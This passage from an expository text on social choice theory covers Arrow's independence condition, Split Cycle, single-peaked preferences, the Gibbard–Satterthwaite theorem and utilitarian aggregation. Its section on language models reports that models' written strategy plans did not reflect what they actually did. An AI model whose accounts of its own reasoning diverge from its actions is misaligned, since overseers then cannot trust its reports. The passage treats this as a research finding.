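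Arrow later added that a group can't observe preferences about unavailable options, but this argument doesn't apply to options on the ballot. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Al Gore and George W. Bush, but independence also excludes opinions of Ralph Nader, who was running.

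There are better defences of independence. Iain McLean argues that a rule without it is wide open to manipulation. The ballot above is an example if B E D C A was the agent's honest ranking, because the false ballot then replaced D with an option the agent likes better. John Patty and Elizabeth Penn proved that independence is equivalent to a kind of stability, in which one agent swapping two neighbouring options on its ballot can change the collective order only for those two.

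*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) gives a case where this mild-sounding demand looks wrong. Suppose three agents rank the options a b c, b a c and c a b. Then a beats both rivals by two votes to one, b beats c, and the natural collective ranking is a b c. Now suppose the second agent swaps a and c and reports b c a. The majority preferences then form Condorcet's cycle, and a rule that treats agents and options alike can only declare a three-way tie. So a no longer ranks above b, although no agent has changed its mind about a and b.

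*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) argues that the independence condition is partly right. The size of a's advantage over b depends only on how agents order those two options. But whether that advantage is enough to rank a above b depends on the rest of the profile, much as whether someone counts as tall depends on the comparison group. On this view, the problem with independence is that it applies the same standard to coherent and cyclic profiles.

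Eric Maskin objects on different grounds in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). He calls the condition "unjustifiably stringent" because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly agents prefer one option to another. His modified version lets the collective order of x and y also depend on which options each agent ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version together with several conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet.

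Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of agents. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups by adding a condition that limits how much a small change in preferences can alter the outcome. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also includes a finite version for more than three options. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that with exactly three options, rules other than Borda can meet the modified condition.

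Maskin also claims that the modified condition still rules out spoilers. This is true of the kind he describes, where agents move a third option from the bottom of their ballots to the top and split the vote, but not of an option ranked between the two contenders. In the 55-agent profile, C keeps E from winning under Borda because nine agents rank D above C and C above E, while only two rank E above C and C above D. Holliday and Pacuit therefore reject the modified condition along with Arrow's.

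Weakening independence slightly isn't enough to keep all the other demands. A weaker version lets changes in how agents rank other options turn a strict collective preference into a tie, as in the three-agent example, but never reverse it. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that, with four or more options, any Pareto-efficient ranking rule that meets this weaker condition gives some agent a veto over every pair, so it can't be anonymous. Every anonymous, Pareto-efficient ranking rule for four or more options must therefore sometimes reverse a strict preference when agents change only their rankings of other options, as Borda did with D and E.

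Giving up Pareto efficiency helps even less. Suppose we replace it with a weaker requirement that, for any two options, the rule ranks the first above the second for at least one profile of individual preferences. The remaining rules then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, an agent whose preferences the collective ranking always reverses.

### If the collective ranking need not be transitive

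The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had demanded of groups a consistency that belongs to individuals. Arrow replied that with a transitive ranking, the final choice doesn't depend on the order in which the options are compared. The order does matter in Condorcet's cycle, where the ballots are a b c, b c a and c a b. Suppose the agents vote on two options and then pit the winner against the third. Whoever sets the agenda can then pick the outcome, because c wins if the first vote is between a and b, a wins if it is between b and c, and b wins if it is between a and c.

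Requiring only strict collective preferences to be transitive, and not ties, is enough to prevent this. Suppose one agent ranks c a b, another ranks b c a, and the rule declares a tie whenever they disagree. Then c ranks above a, while b ties with both. Sen showed that some rules without a dictator meet this weaker condition and all of Arrow's other conditions.

Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that each of those rules has an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block any strict preference that goes against their own. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If Ana and the planner form the oligarchy in the car, the coast and the motorway tie with each other and rank above the pass, and Ben has no say. If all three belong to it, all the routes tie, because Ana's ranking is the reverse of Ben's.

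We could relax the condition further and exclude only cycles of strict preference. One such rule ranks x above y only if a large enough share of the agents prefers x. With five options, requiring a share above four-fifths prevents cycles. A cycle would have at most five steps, and fewer than a fifth of the agents would disagree with each step, so at least one agent would have to agree with all of them. That agent's own ranking would then be circular, which is impossible.

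Such a high threshold settles very little. With 55 agents it takes 45 votes, and the largest majority in the 55-agent profile is D's 43 to 12 over C, so all five options tie. No other rule can do better on this profile if it treats agents and options alike and satisfies monotonicity and independence. A 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb shows that if the agents are divided into as many groups as there are options, at least one group has a veto. If the 55 agents are divided into five groups of eleven, one group has a veto, and by anonymity so does any other group of eleven. At least twelve agents oppose the majority on every pair, so they can block every strict preference. Such a threshold might be tolerable for small committees that prize consensus, as Holliday and Kelley allow, but it would rarely settle an election.

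Holliday and Pacuit therefore relax both conditions at once. Their rule, Split Cycle, discards the victory with the smallest margin in each majority cycle and keeps the rest. In the 19-agent example, where X beats Y by 1, Y beats Z by 9 and Z beats X by 7, it discards X's victory and leaves Y undefeated. The result isn't transitive, since Y defeats Z and Z defeats X, but Y does not defeat X. Split Cycle may also leave several options undefeated, in which case picking one winner requires a tie-breaker. These drawbacks seem less serious than giving every fifth of the group a veto.

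### Options on a line

Arrow's first condition requires the rule to accept every profile. Of his conditions, this is the one real preferences are most likely to make unnecessary. The standard case is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Five agents choosing a temperature for a shared office might have such preferences.

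| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18° | 19° | 20° | 22° | 22° |
| Second | 19° | 18° | 21° | 21° | 21° |
| Third | 20° | 20° | 19° | 20° | 20° |
| Fourth | 21° | 21° | 22° | 19° | 19° |
| Fifth | 22° | 22° | 18° | 18° | 18° |

Plurality picks 22°. The five favourites in order are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 22, so the median is 20°. It beats every other setting head-to-head with at least three of the five votes. Agents 1, 2 and 3, whose favourites are 20° or cooler, prefer it to any warmer setting, and agents 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to any cooler one.

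Black proved that when the number of agents is odd, the median favourite always wins in this way and the pairwise majorities form a complete and transitive ranking. In this example, the ranking is 20, 21, 19, 22, 18. Majority rule also satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence, so it meets all of Arrow's other conditions on single-peaked profiles.

This ranking matches agent 3's ballot exactly, which may look suspicious. But agent 3 prevails only because its favourite happens to be in the middle. If agent 1 came to like 21° best, the median would be 21° and agent 3 would lose. (The car works the same way. On a line from coast to motorway to pass, all three ballots are single-peaked, and the planner's favourite is the median.)

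With an even number of agents, ties can make majority rule intransitive. The two agents who ranked c a b and b c a have single-peaked preferences on the line b, c, a, but majority rule ranks c above a and ties b with both. Hervé Moulin avoids such ties by adding a phantom voter with a fixed single-peaked ballot, which makes the number of voters odd. However, the phantom's ballot can decide the outcome. In this example, c wins if the phantom's favourite is a, and b wins if its favourite is b.

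The main weakness of this solution is that nobody can guarantee single-peaked ballots. As Holliday and Kelley observe, a democracy can't write into its constitution that an election has no result if the ballots fail a mathematical test. Some choices also produce cycles no matter how predictable the agents are. Suppose three selfish agents are dividing a cake. Splitting it equally between agents 1 and 2 loses to giving two-thirds to agent 2 and the rest to agent 3. That loses to giving two-thirds to agent 3 and the rest to agent 1, which loses to the first split.

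Discussion can sometimes help by bringing preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern, according to evidence from Christian List and colleagues cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For this, the agents only need to agree that temperature is what they are choosing, not on which temperature is best.

### What the theorem does not show

People often read Arrow's theorem to mean that collective choice is impossible, or that all rules are equally bad. The political scientist William Riker drew a similar conclusion in 1982, arguing that the theorem and Condorcet's cycles leave no coherent "will of the people" for a democracy to carry out.

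The theorem shows only that no ranking rule without a dictator can build a transitive ranking for every profile from rankings alone, one pair at a time. Groups can still choose, since Borda, minimax and instant-runoff all return a winner in every profile, apart from ties, and choosing one route for a car doesn't require a full ranking of the others. A rule can also use more than rankings, such as utilities that are comparable between agents, which changes the problem.

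The theorem also does not measure how often or how badly a rule fails. A single pair of profiles is enough to show that a rule violates independence, so two rules can both fail and still perform very differently in practice. Arrow remarked late in life that he had proved only that every system can work badly at times.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) uses a stronger form of Arrow's result, which shows that if a rule for three options satisfies independence and almost never produces a cycle on random ballots, it must be close to a dictatorship or to one of a few other unacceptable rules. So no sensible rule that satisfies independence can bring the cycle rate on random ballots close to zero. But random ballots produce far more cycles than political elections do.

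## Can an agent gain by misreporting its preferences?

Arrow's theorem takes the ballots as given. But agents choose what to report, and an agent can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by submitting a false ballot. Ben could avoid the coast road by falsely naming the motorway as his favourite, and a single agent in the 55-agent profile could change the Borda winner from D to E.

A profitable misreport is a false ballot that, with every other ballot unchanged, gets the agent an outcome it truly prefers to the one its honest ballot would have produced. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent ever has a profitable misreport. Write R₋ᵢ for the ballots of everyone except agent i. A resolute rule f is strategy-proof if, for every agent i, every true ranking Rᵢ, every false ballot R′ᵢ and every R₋ᵢ,

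f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) is at least as good as f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ), judged by Rᵢ.

Under such a rule, an agent doesn't need to guess what the others will do, because honesty is a best response to anything they report. This also protects agents who can't or won't strategise. Boston used to assign school places by a rule under which each school filled its seats with the children who had ranked it first before it considered anyone else. A child who missed out on a popular first choice could find the second choice already full, so it could pay to rank a safer school first. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez pointed out that honest families were at a disadvantage against strategic ones, as Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) recount in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*

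### Four agents change an instant-runoff result

In the 55-agent profile, instant-runoff elects C, and no single agent can change that, but a small group can. Eighteen agents rank the options A D E C B, so C is only their fourth choice. Four of them can change the result by moving D to the top and reporting D A E C B.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
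| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 13 | out |
| 3 | 14 | 26 | out | 15 | out |
| 4 | out | 26 | out | 29 | out |

E is eliminated first, as it was with honest ballots, and again four of its ballots go to B and two to C. But D now has 13 ballots instead of 9, so C is eliminated next. Ten of C's ballots go to B, and the two that started with E go to D. A is now last by one ballot, and all fourteen of its ballots go to D, which beats B by 29 to 26. The four agents get their second choice instead of their fourth.

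The plan is risky. If only three agents switch, C and D tie for last place in the second round with 12 ballots each. If the tie-breaker removes D, C wins as before. If it removes C, D trails A by 14 to 15 in the next round and drops out, and B, the last choice of everyone who took part in the plan, then beats A by 37 to 18.

The other agents can also respond. D is the fourth choice of the ten agents who rank C B E D A. If they all move E to the top, C has no first places and drops out, B drops out next, and B's twelve ballots bring E to 28, a majority. The definition of a profitable misreport holds the other ballots fixed, so we can't use it to work out where such a series of moves would end.

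False ballots don't always make the outcome worse for everyone else. The first misreport wasn't bad for the group as a whole, since 43 of the 55 agents prefer D to C. The problem with false ballots is that they make the result depend on which agents are well informed and well organised.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable voting rule could avoid this problem. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Their theorem covers resolute rules that accept every profile of rankings and under which at least three options can win. Any such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship.

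The relevant number is how many options can win, not how many are on the ballot. For our three travellers, a rule that ignores the pass and takes a majority vote between the coast and the motorway is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

One proof turns a strategy-proof rule f into a ranking rule and then applies Arrow's theorem. For simplicity, we assume that ballots have no ties and every option can win.

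First, a winner keeps winning as long as no agent moves it down relative to another option. Suppose x wins, and one agent then changes its ballot but keeps below x every option that was already there. Suppose also that this change makes another option, y, win. If the old ballot ranked y above x, an agent whose true preferences matched the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranked y below x, so does the new one, and an agent whose true preferences matched the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so x still wins.

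Second, y can't win if every agent ranks x above it. If y did win, it would still win after every agent moved x to first place and y to second. But x wins in some profile, and it would still win after every agent in that profile moved it to first place and reordered the other alternatives in any way. The agents could therefore arrive at the same ballots on which y wins, and a resolute rule can't have two winners.

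Now build the collective ranking. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot without changing how any agent orders the two, and see which one f picks. It must pick one of them, because every agent ranks both above everything else. The winner goes higher in the collective ranking. This ranking rule meets Arrow's conditions:

- It is Pareto efficient, by the second step.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rearranging the options below x and y doesn't push the winner down, so only the agents' order of x and y matters.
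- It is transitive. Move any three options to the top of every ballot, and one of them must win. Moving either loser into third place everywhere doesn't hurt the winner, so the winner ranks above both of the others and the three can't form a cycle.

By Arrow's theorem, the ranking rule has a dictator, and that agent is also a dictator under f. If f picked y when the dictator's favourite was x, y would still win after every agent moved x and y to the top. The collective ranking would then put y above x even though the dictator prefers x, which is a contradiction.

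The proof also affects the argument over independence, because it shows that a strategy-proof rule with three or more possible winners must satisfy independence and be a dictatorship. This holds even if one rejects independence as a requirement on rules, as Maskin does.

The theorem shows that each non-dictatorial rule has at least one profile where an agent can gain by misreporting, but not how common such profiles are or how easily an agent could recognise one. The result also fails in some cases that its assumptions exclude.

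### Rules that make honesty safe

With two options, majority rule is strategy-proof. An agent that switches its vote can only help the option it likes less.

Median rules do the same for single-peaked preferences. In the office from the previous section, the five favourite temperatures were 18°, 19°, 20°, 22° and 22°, and the median was 20°. An agent who wants 22° can't raise the median by claiming to want 30°, because its vote is already above 20°. It could change the result only by reporting a temperature below 20°, which would move the median further from 22°. If the office used the average instead, agents could gain by exaggerating. The average of the true favourites is 20.2°, but the agent who wants 18° could lower it to 18.6° by reporting 10°.

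In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the rules for single-peaked preferences that use only the agents' reported favourites and are anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. Each rule adds n − 1 fixed phantom votes to the n real ones and takes the median. For example, five agents require four phantoms. If two are at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the rule picks the ordinary median of the real votes. If all four are at the coldest setting, the rule always picks the coldest favourite.

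This exception can fail when the options vary in more than one dimension. If the office also votes on brightness, taking the median of each still works when nobody's ideal temperature depends on the brightness. But Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that if preferences can include even slight dependence of this kind, a strategy-proof rule that always adopts a unanimous favourite must be a dictatorship.

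A rule can also use chance. Under random dictatorship, the group draws one agent at random and adopts that agent's favourite option. An agent does best by reporting its true favourite, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the group then adopts whatever option the ballot names. The rule treats all agents alike and never picks an option if there is another that every agent prefers.

It also gives no weight to compromise. In the 55-agent profile, it picks A with probability 18/55 (about 33 percent), although 37 agents rank A last. E, the Condorcet winner, has the lowest chance at 11 percent. Another strategy-proof lottery draws two options at random and takes a majority vote between them. It does much better here because E wins whenever E is drawn, which gives E a 40 percent chance, compared with 30 for D, 20 for C, 10 for B and none for A. But this lottery can draw two options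 that everyone dislikes, and it must then pick one of them.

A rule that uses chance is strategy-proof if no false ballot can raise an agent's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the agent's true ranking. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every such rule is, like the two above, a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single agent's ballot or has at most two possible winners. If there are three or more options and the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, only random dictatorship qualifies, possibly with unequal chances for the agents.

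### Can computation protect a rule?

Because a profitable misreport does no harm if no agent can find it, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) asked how much computation an agent needs to find one when it knows all the other ballots.

Under many rules, an agent can find a useful false ballot with very little computation. To elect a particular option under Borda, the agent puts it first and then fills the places below one at a time, each with an option that can take those points without overtaking the target. If no option fits a place, no ballot can elect the target. In the 55-agent profile, an agent who ranks B E D C A can use this method to change the winner from D to E. Putting E first brings it to 135 points. D already has 134 from the other ballots, so it has to go last, and B, C and A fill the middle places. The agent can't elect its favourite, B, because B could reach only 101 points.

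The three authors also found a rule for which no such shortcut is likely to exist, a version of Copeland's rule that breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options each contender has beaten. Finding a profitable misreport under it is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for single transferable vote, which is the same as instant-runoff when there is one winner. One ballot can change who is eliminated early, and each elimination redistributes ballots and affects the next. Walsh (2009) notes in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* that single transferable vote, unlike many other rules, is hard to manipulate even for a single agent with full information.

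These results apply only when the number of options can grow. With five options, there are 120 possible rankings and a computer can quickly try them all, but with twenty there are more than two quintillion.

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate because of a few contrived elections, even if every ordinary election is easy to manipulate. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) tested this on elections drawn from several distributions, including real elections. In almost every case, a program could easily find a profitable misreport for a single agent or prove that none existed. His earlier paper left open whether the same holds for groups of agents.

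Mathematicians have looked for a more general answer in quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. These assume that each agent draws its ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, considered neutral rules with n agents and q ≥ 4 options. They showed that the share of profiles with a profitable misreport is at least

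10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the rule is from the nearest dictatorship. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) addresses the same problem for rules that may favour some options.

An agent may not need a clever search to find a false ballot that helps it. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* shows that, with three options, a random false ballot from a random agent helps that agent with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. For more options, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a similar test that picks a random agent and shuffles four neighbouring options on its ballot. The chance of success can shrink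 as the election grows, but no faster than a polynomial, so an agent that keeps trying random changes on random profiles should find an opportunity without an astronomical number of attempts.

For 55 agents and five options, the bound from Isaksson and colleagues is less than one in 10³⁰, so it guarantees practically nothing for a group that size. The bound matters because it shows that no sensible rule can make opportunities to gain by misreporting exponentially rare on random ballots. Walsh's experiments are better evidence about ordinary elections. Together, the bound and the experiments suggest that computational hardness is a weak defence, at least against an agent that knows how everyone else will vote.

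### Neural networks with limited information

Agents rarely know that much. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how well an agent can do with only a rough idea of the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 simple neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 agents and three to six options. Each network received its agent's utilities and one of six kinds of information, such as the number of first-place votes for each option, the winner of each pairwise contest, or just the winner under honest voting. It then chose a ranking to submit, while everyone else voted honestly.

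The researchers measured the average gain in expected utility over an honest ballot, as a share of the gap between the agent's best and worst options. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot and always submitted its best possible one. Some networks did worse than an honest ballot.

The comparison covered eight rules: plurality, Borda, instant-runoff, minimax, Split Cycle, Black's rule, Nanson's rule and Stable Voting. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. Stable Voting is a version of Split Cycle that produces fewer ties.

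Borda and plurality were highly manipulable even with limited information, and Black's rule inherited much of Borda's weakness. Even small networks could exploit Borda. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. In tests that placed agents and options at random points in a two-dimensional space, with agents preferring nearby options, even the best networks couldn't gain by misreporting under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

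Instant-runoff also resisted the networks well, although the ideal manipulator could exploit it more than it could exploit some other rules. This resistance seems to come from how much an agent needs to know to manipulate it. But a network given only the honest winner still achieved 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant-runoff. The same information was almost useless, or even harmful, against minimax and Split Cycle.

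In two of the three models used to generate elections, knowing who won each pairwise contest was enough for large networks to gain by misreporting under all eight rules. First-place totals, which an ordinary opinion poll gives, helped little with six options except under plurality. The networks also learned to gain by misreporting under Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options can grow.

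These results are a good reason to prefer minimax or Split Cycle to Borda in a small committee where one member might misreport their preferences. They are weaker evidence about groups where several agents misreport, because each network faced only honest opponents. They also don't cover large elections, where a single ballot almost never changes the result.

### Language models as agents

Language models can read a description of a rule and decide how to vote without any special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether they find profitable misreports. It contains 600 elections under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff and Copeland's rule, each with five agents and three to five options. The model controls one agent and sees the other four ballots. A program tries every possible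 ballot in advance to find which ones would succeed. Half of the elections contain a profitable misreport, so the benchmark can also test whether a model misreports when it has nothing to gain.

The paper gives baselines but no results from language models, so it doesn't answer the question in its title. Among elections with a profitable misreport, a random valid ballot succeeds 22 percent of the time overall, 13 percent under Borda, and 30 percent under instant-runoff. These rates don't contradict the results for neural networks, because the designers chose equal numbers of manipulable elections for each rule. The baselines don't measure how often each rule creates an opportunity to gain by misreporting.

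Experiments on matching provide measurements. A matching rule assigns each agent its own place, such as at a school or company, instead of choosing one outcome for everyone. Because agents usually care only about their own place, strategy-proof rules without a dictator are possible. One is random serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns in a random order and each gets its favourite remaining place. Another is deferred acceptance, in which students apply to schools in order of preference and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants. Rejected students apply to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. Reporting honestly is always a best strategy for the students.

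Hoshino and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as applicants in markets with five applicants and five places. The models knew everyone's preferences, which made strategic misreporting as easy as possible. Under deferred acceptance, they reported honestly substantially more often than human subjects in an earlier experiment, whose honesty rates were 45 to 55 percent.

But incentives alone didn't explain how honestly the models reported. Top trading cycles, a rule that lets applicants trade their priorities at different schools, is strategy-proof, yet the models weren't always more honest under it than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. If all applicants had reported honestly, top trading cycles would have produced a Pareto-efficient result in every market tested. In some of the job markets it did so less than half the time, so some applicants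 must have misreported with nothing to gain.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied such mistakes in *Engineering Simplicity*. They chose four older models that still made errors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that more capable models were often close to honest already. Under deferred acceptance, the older models put an average of 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. They also misreported in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. Many bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

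A short explanation helped the models more than a request to think strategically. Telling them that a rejection under deferred acceptance only redirects an applicant to the next choice reduced the error rate from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. In the auctions, where values were between $0 and $49, a similar explanation reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to consider what their opponents would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

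The models' written plans were a poor guide to these changes. None of the 600 plans written after the auction explanation repeated why honest bidding is safe, even though the bids had improved. Anyone checking whether a model reports its preferences honestly should therefore compare its ballots with the preferences it was given, rather than rely on its account of its strategy.

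## What changes when strength of preference counts?

No rule described so far can tell whether Ben mildly dislikes the coast road or dreads it. Suppose each agent i instead reports a utility uᵢ(x) for every option x. A rule can then weigh one agent's large loss against several small gains, and there are three standard ways to do it:

- The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum, u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x).
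- Maximin picks the option with the largest minimum, so it looks only at the worst-off agent.
- The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product, u₁(x) × … × uₙ(x). It needs a zero point for each agent and no utilities below it. In Nash's bargaining theory, zero is what the agent gets if talks fail.

The three rules can disagree even with three agents and three options:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
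|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Z | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 192 |

The sum picks X, maximin picks Y and the product picks Z. Compared with Z, X leaves agent 3 with nothing, but the other two gain 4 between them and the sum depends only on total utility. Under maximin, agents 1 and 2 lose 6 between them compared with Z so that agent 3 can gain 2. The product depends on proportional changes. Going from Z to Y raises agent 3's utility by two-thirds but cuts the other two agents' utilities by three-eighths each, so the product falls.

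### Comparing one agent's numbers with another's

If we double all of agent 3's numbers, the sums become 20, 20 and 22, the minimums 0, 5 and 6, and the products 0, 250 and 384. All three rules now pick Z. This is a change for the sum and minimum rules, but the product rule's choice stays the same because doubling one agent's numbers doubles every product.

Agent 3 may be counting in half-units, with its preferences unchanged. To use the sum or maximin, we have to know whether a 10 from agent 3 means as much as a 10 from agent 1, and we can't determine that from either agent's own preferences. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

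The product avoids this difficulty but depends on where each agent's zero lies. If we add 10 to agent 3's original numbers instead of doubling them, the products become 1,000, 375 and 832, and the choice moves from Z to X. Adding 10 doesn't change which option has the highest sum, because every total rises by 10.

In 1970 Amartya Sen turned these observations into a general framework. A rule turns a profile of utilities into a ranking, and it must give the same ranking for any two profiles that differ only in ways we regard as meaningless. The more we can compare utilities, the fewer differences between profiles count as meaningless.

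| What we can compare | Changes that must not matter | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of options within each agent | any increasing transformation, separately for each agent | only dictatorships |
| Differences within each agent, nothing between agents | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | only dictatorships |
| Levels between agents | the same increasing transformation for all | maximin |
| Differences between agents | uᵢ → auᵢ + bᵢ | the sum |
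| Levels and differences between agents | uᵢ → auᵢ + b | the sum, maximin and some mixtures |
| Proportions within each agent, from a fixed zero | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ | the product |

Every a in the table is positive, and the last column assumes Arrow's other conditions. The second row is Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem. The theorem still holds for utilities if we can't compare them between agents, even though utilities contain more information than rankings.

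In this framework, independence means that the order of X and Z can depend only on the agents' utilities for X and Z. Suppose agent 1 reports 10 for X and 8 for Z. A permitted change of scale turns these into 1 and 0, or into a million and 0, so the size of the gap can't affect the result. The rule can use only the fact that agent 1 prefers X to Z, which a ranking would also have shown. Agent 1's gap between X and Z is smaller than its gap between Z and Y, but a rule could use this only by looking at Y, which independence rules out.

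Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if differences in utility can be compared between agents but levels cannot, adding up utilities is the only anonymous rule that meets Arrow's conditions. Their result requires a slightly stronger Pareto condition, which also counts it as an improvement when one agent gains and nobody loses.

Roberts (2006) shows that even when levels and differences are both comparable, rules must ignore a range of distributional concerns. Suppose we add up the square roots of the utilities so that gains count for more when they go to agents who have little. This rule picks Z in the original example, but it picks X if we add 100 to every number in the table, which should change nothing when utilities have no meaningful zero.

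Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", because no one's choices could reveal the answer. Sen replied by asking whether Nero could have gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. If the answer is obviously no, then some rough comparisons make sense, and they may be enough to make a decision. Suppose we multiply agent 3's original numbers by k. X has the highest sum if k is below 4/3, Z if it is between 4/3 and 3, and Y if it is above 3. So we could choose Z knowing only that each of agent 3's units is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 of anyone else's.

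### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a few principles about risk are enough to justify adding utilities. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, which give each option some probability. An agent obeys expected utility theory if it ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions ranks them this way, and that these preferences determine its utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. For example, if Ana is indifferent between the motorway and a coin toss between the coast and the pass, her utility for the motorway is halfway between her utilities for the other two.

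Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three conditions:

1. Each agent's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking does too.
3. If every agent finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does the group. If some agent also strictly prefers p, the group does as well.

The group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum,

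U(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p),

where Uᵢ(p) is agent i's expected utility and each weight aᵢ is positive.

The proof starts with two lotteries between which every agent is indifferent. Condition 3 applies in both directions, so the group is indifferent too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of the agents' expected utilities. Now toss a coin to choose between lotteries p and q. Each agent's expected utility is halfway between its values for p and q, and the same is true of the group's. A function that always sends midpoints to midpoints in this way can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Finally, if one agent's utility rises while the others' stay the same, condition 3 makes the group's utility rise, so that agent's weight is positive. (If no lottery changes one agent's utility alone, it takes a longer argument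 to find positive weights.)

The theorem excludes maximin, which scores each outcome by the utility of the group's worst-off member. Suppose two agents can have either utilities of (4, 4) for certain or a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. But maximin scores both results of the toss 0 and the certain outcome 4, so a group that follows it overrules a unanimous preference.

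A defender of maximin can answer that one agent will end up with nothing, and that this should matter more to the group than what the agents wanted beforehand. That means rejecting condition 3. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object to the same condition because a unanimous preference may depend on factual beliefs, which don't deserve the same deference as tastes. Peter Diamond attacked condition 2 in 1967. If a group is indifferent between giving an indivisible prize to Ana and giving it to Ben, expected utility theory requires it to rank a coin toss between them as equally good, although the toss seems fairer. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that nearly satisfies condition 3 must still use something close to a weighted sum.

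### Is it really utilitarianism?

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had anything to do with utilitarianism, which is about adding up well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries. Suppose Ana's utilities are 0 for the pass, 5 for the motorway and 10 for the coast. Perhaps she would enjoy the motorway only three-tenths as much as the coast, but accepts it in place of the coin toss because she hates gambling. If so, adding her 5 to other agents' numbers would not be adding up well-being.

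John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The squares of Ana's utilities, or any other increasing transformation of them, represent the same ranking of options. With those numbers, the group's formula is no longer a plain sum. Expected utility theory uses the original numbers because with them a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which is no reason to think that they measure how well her life goes.

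Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting from well-being. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, w₁ + … + wₙ, and assume only that each agent prefers outcomes that give it more welfare. Suppose this utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it meets Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the group's utility is then both an increasing function of total welfare and a sum of separate functions of each agent's welfare:

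f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = g₁(w₁) + … + gₙ(wₙ).

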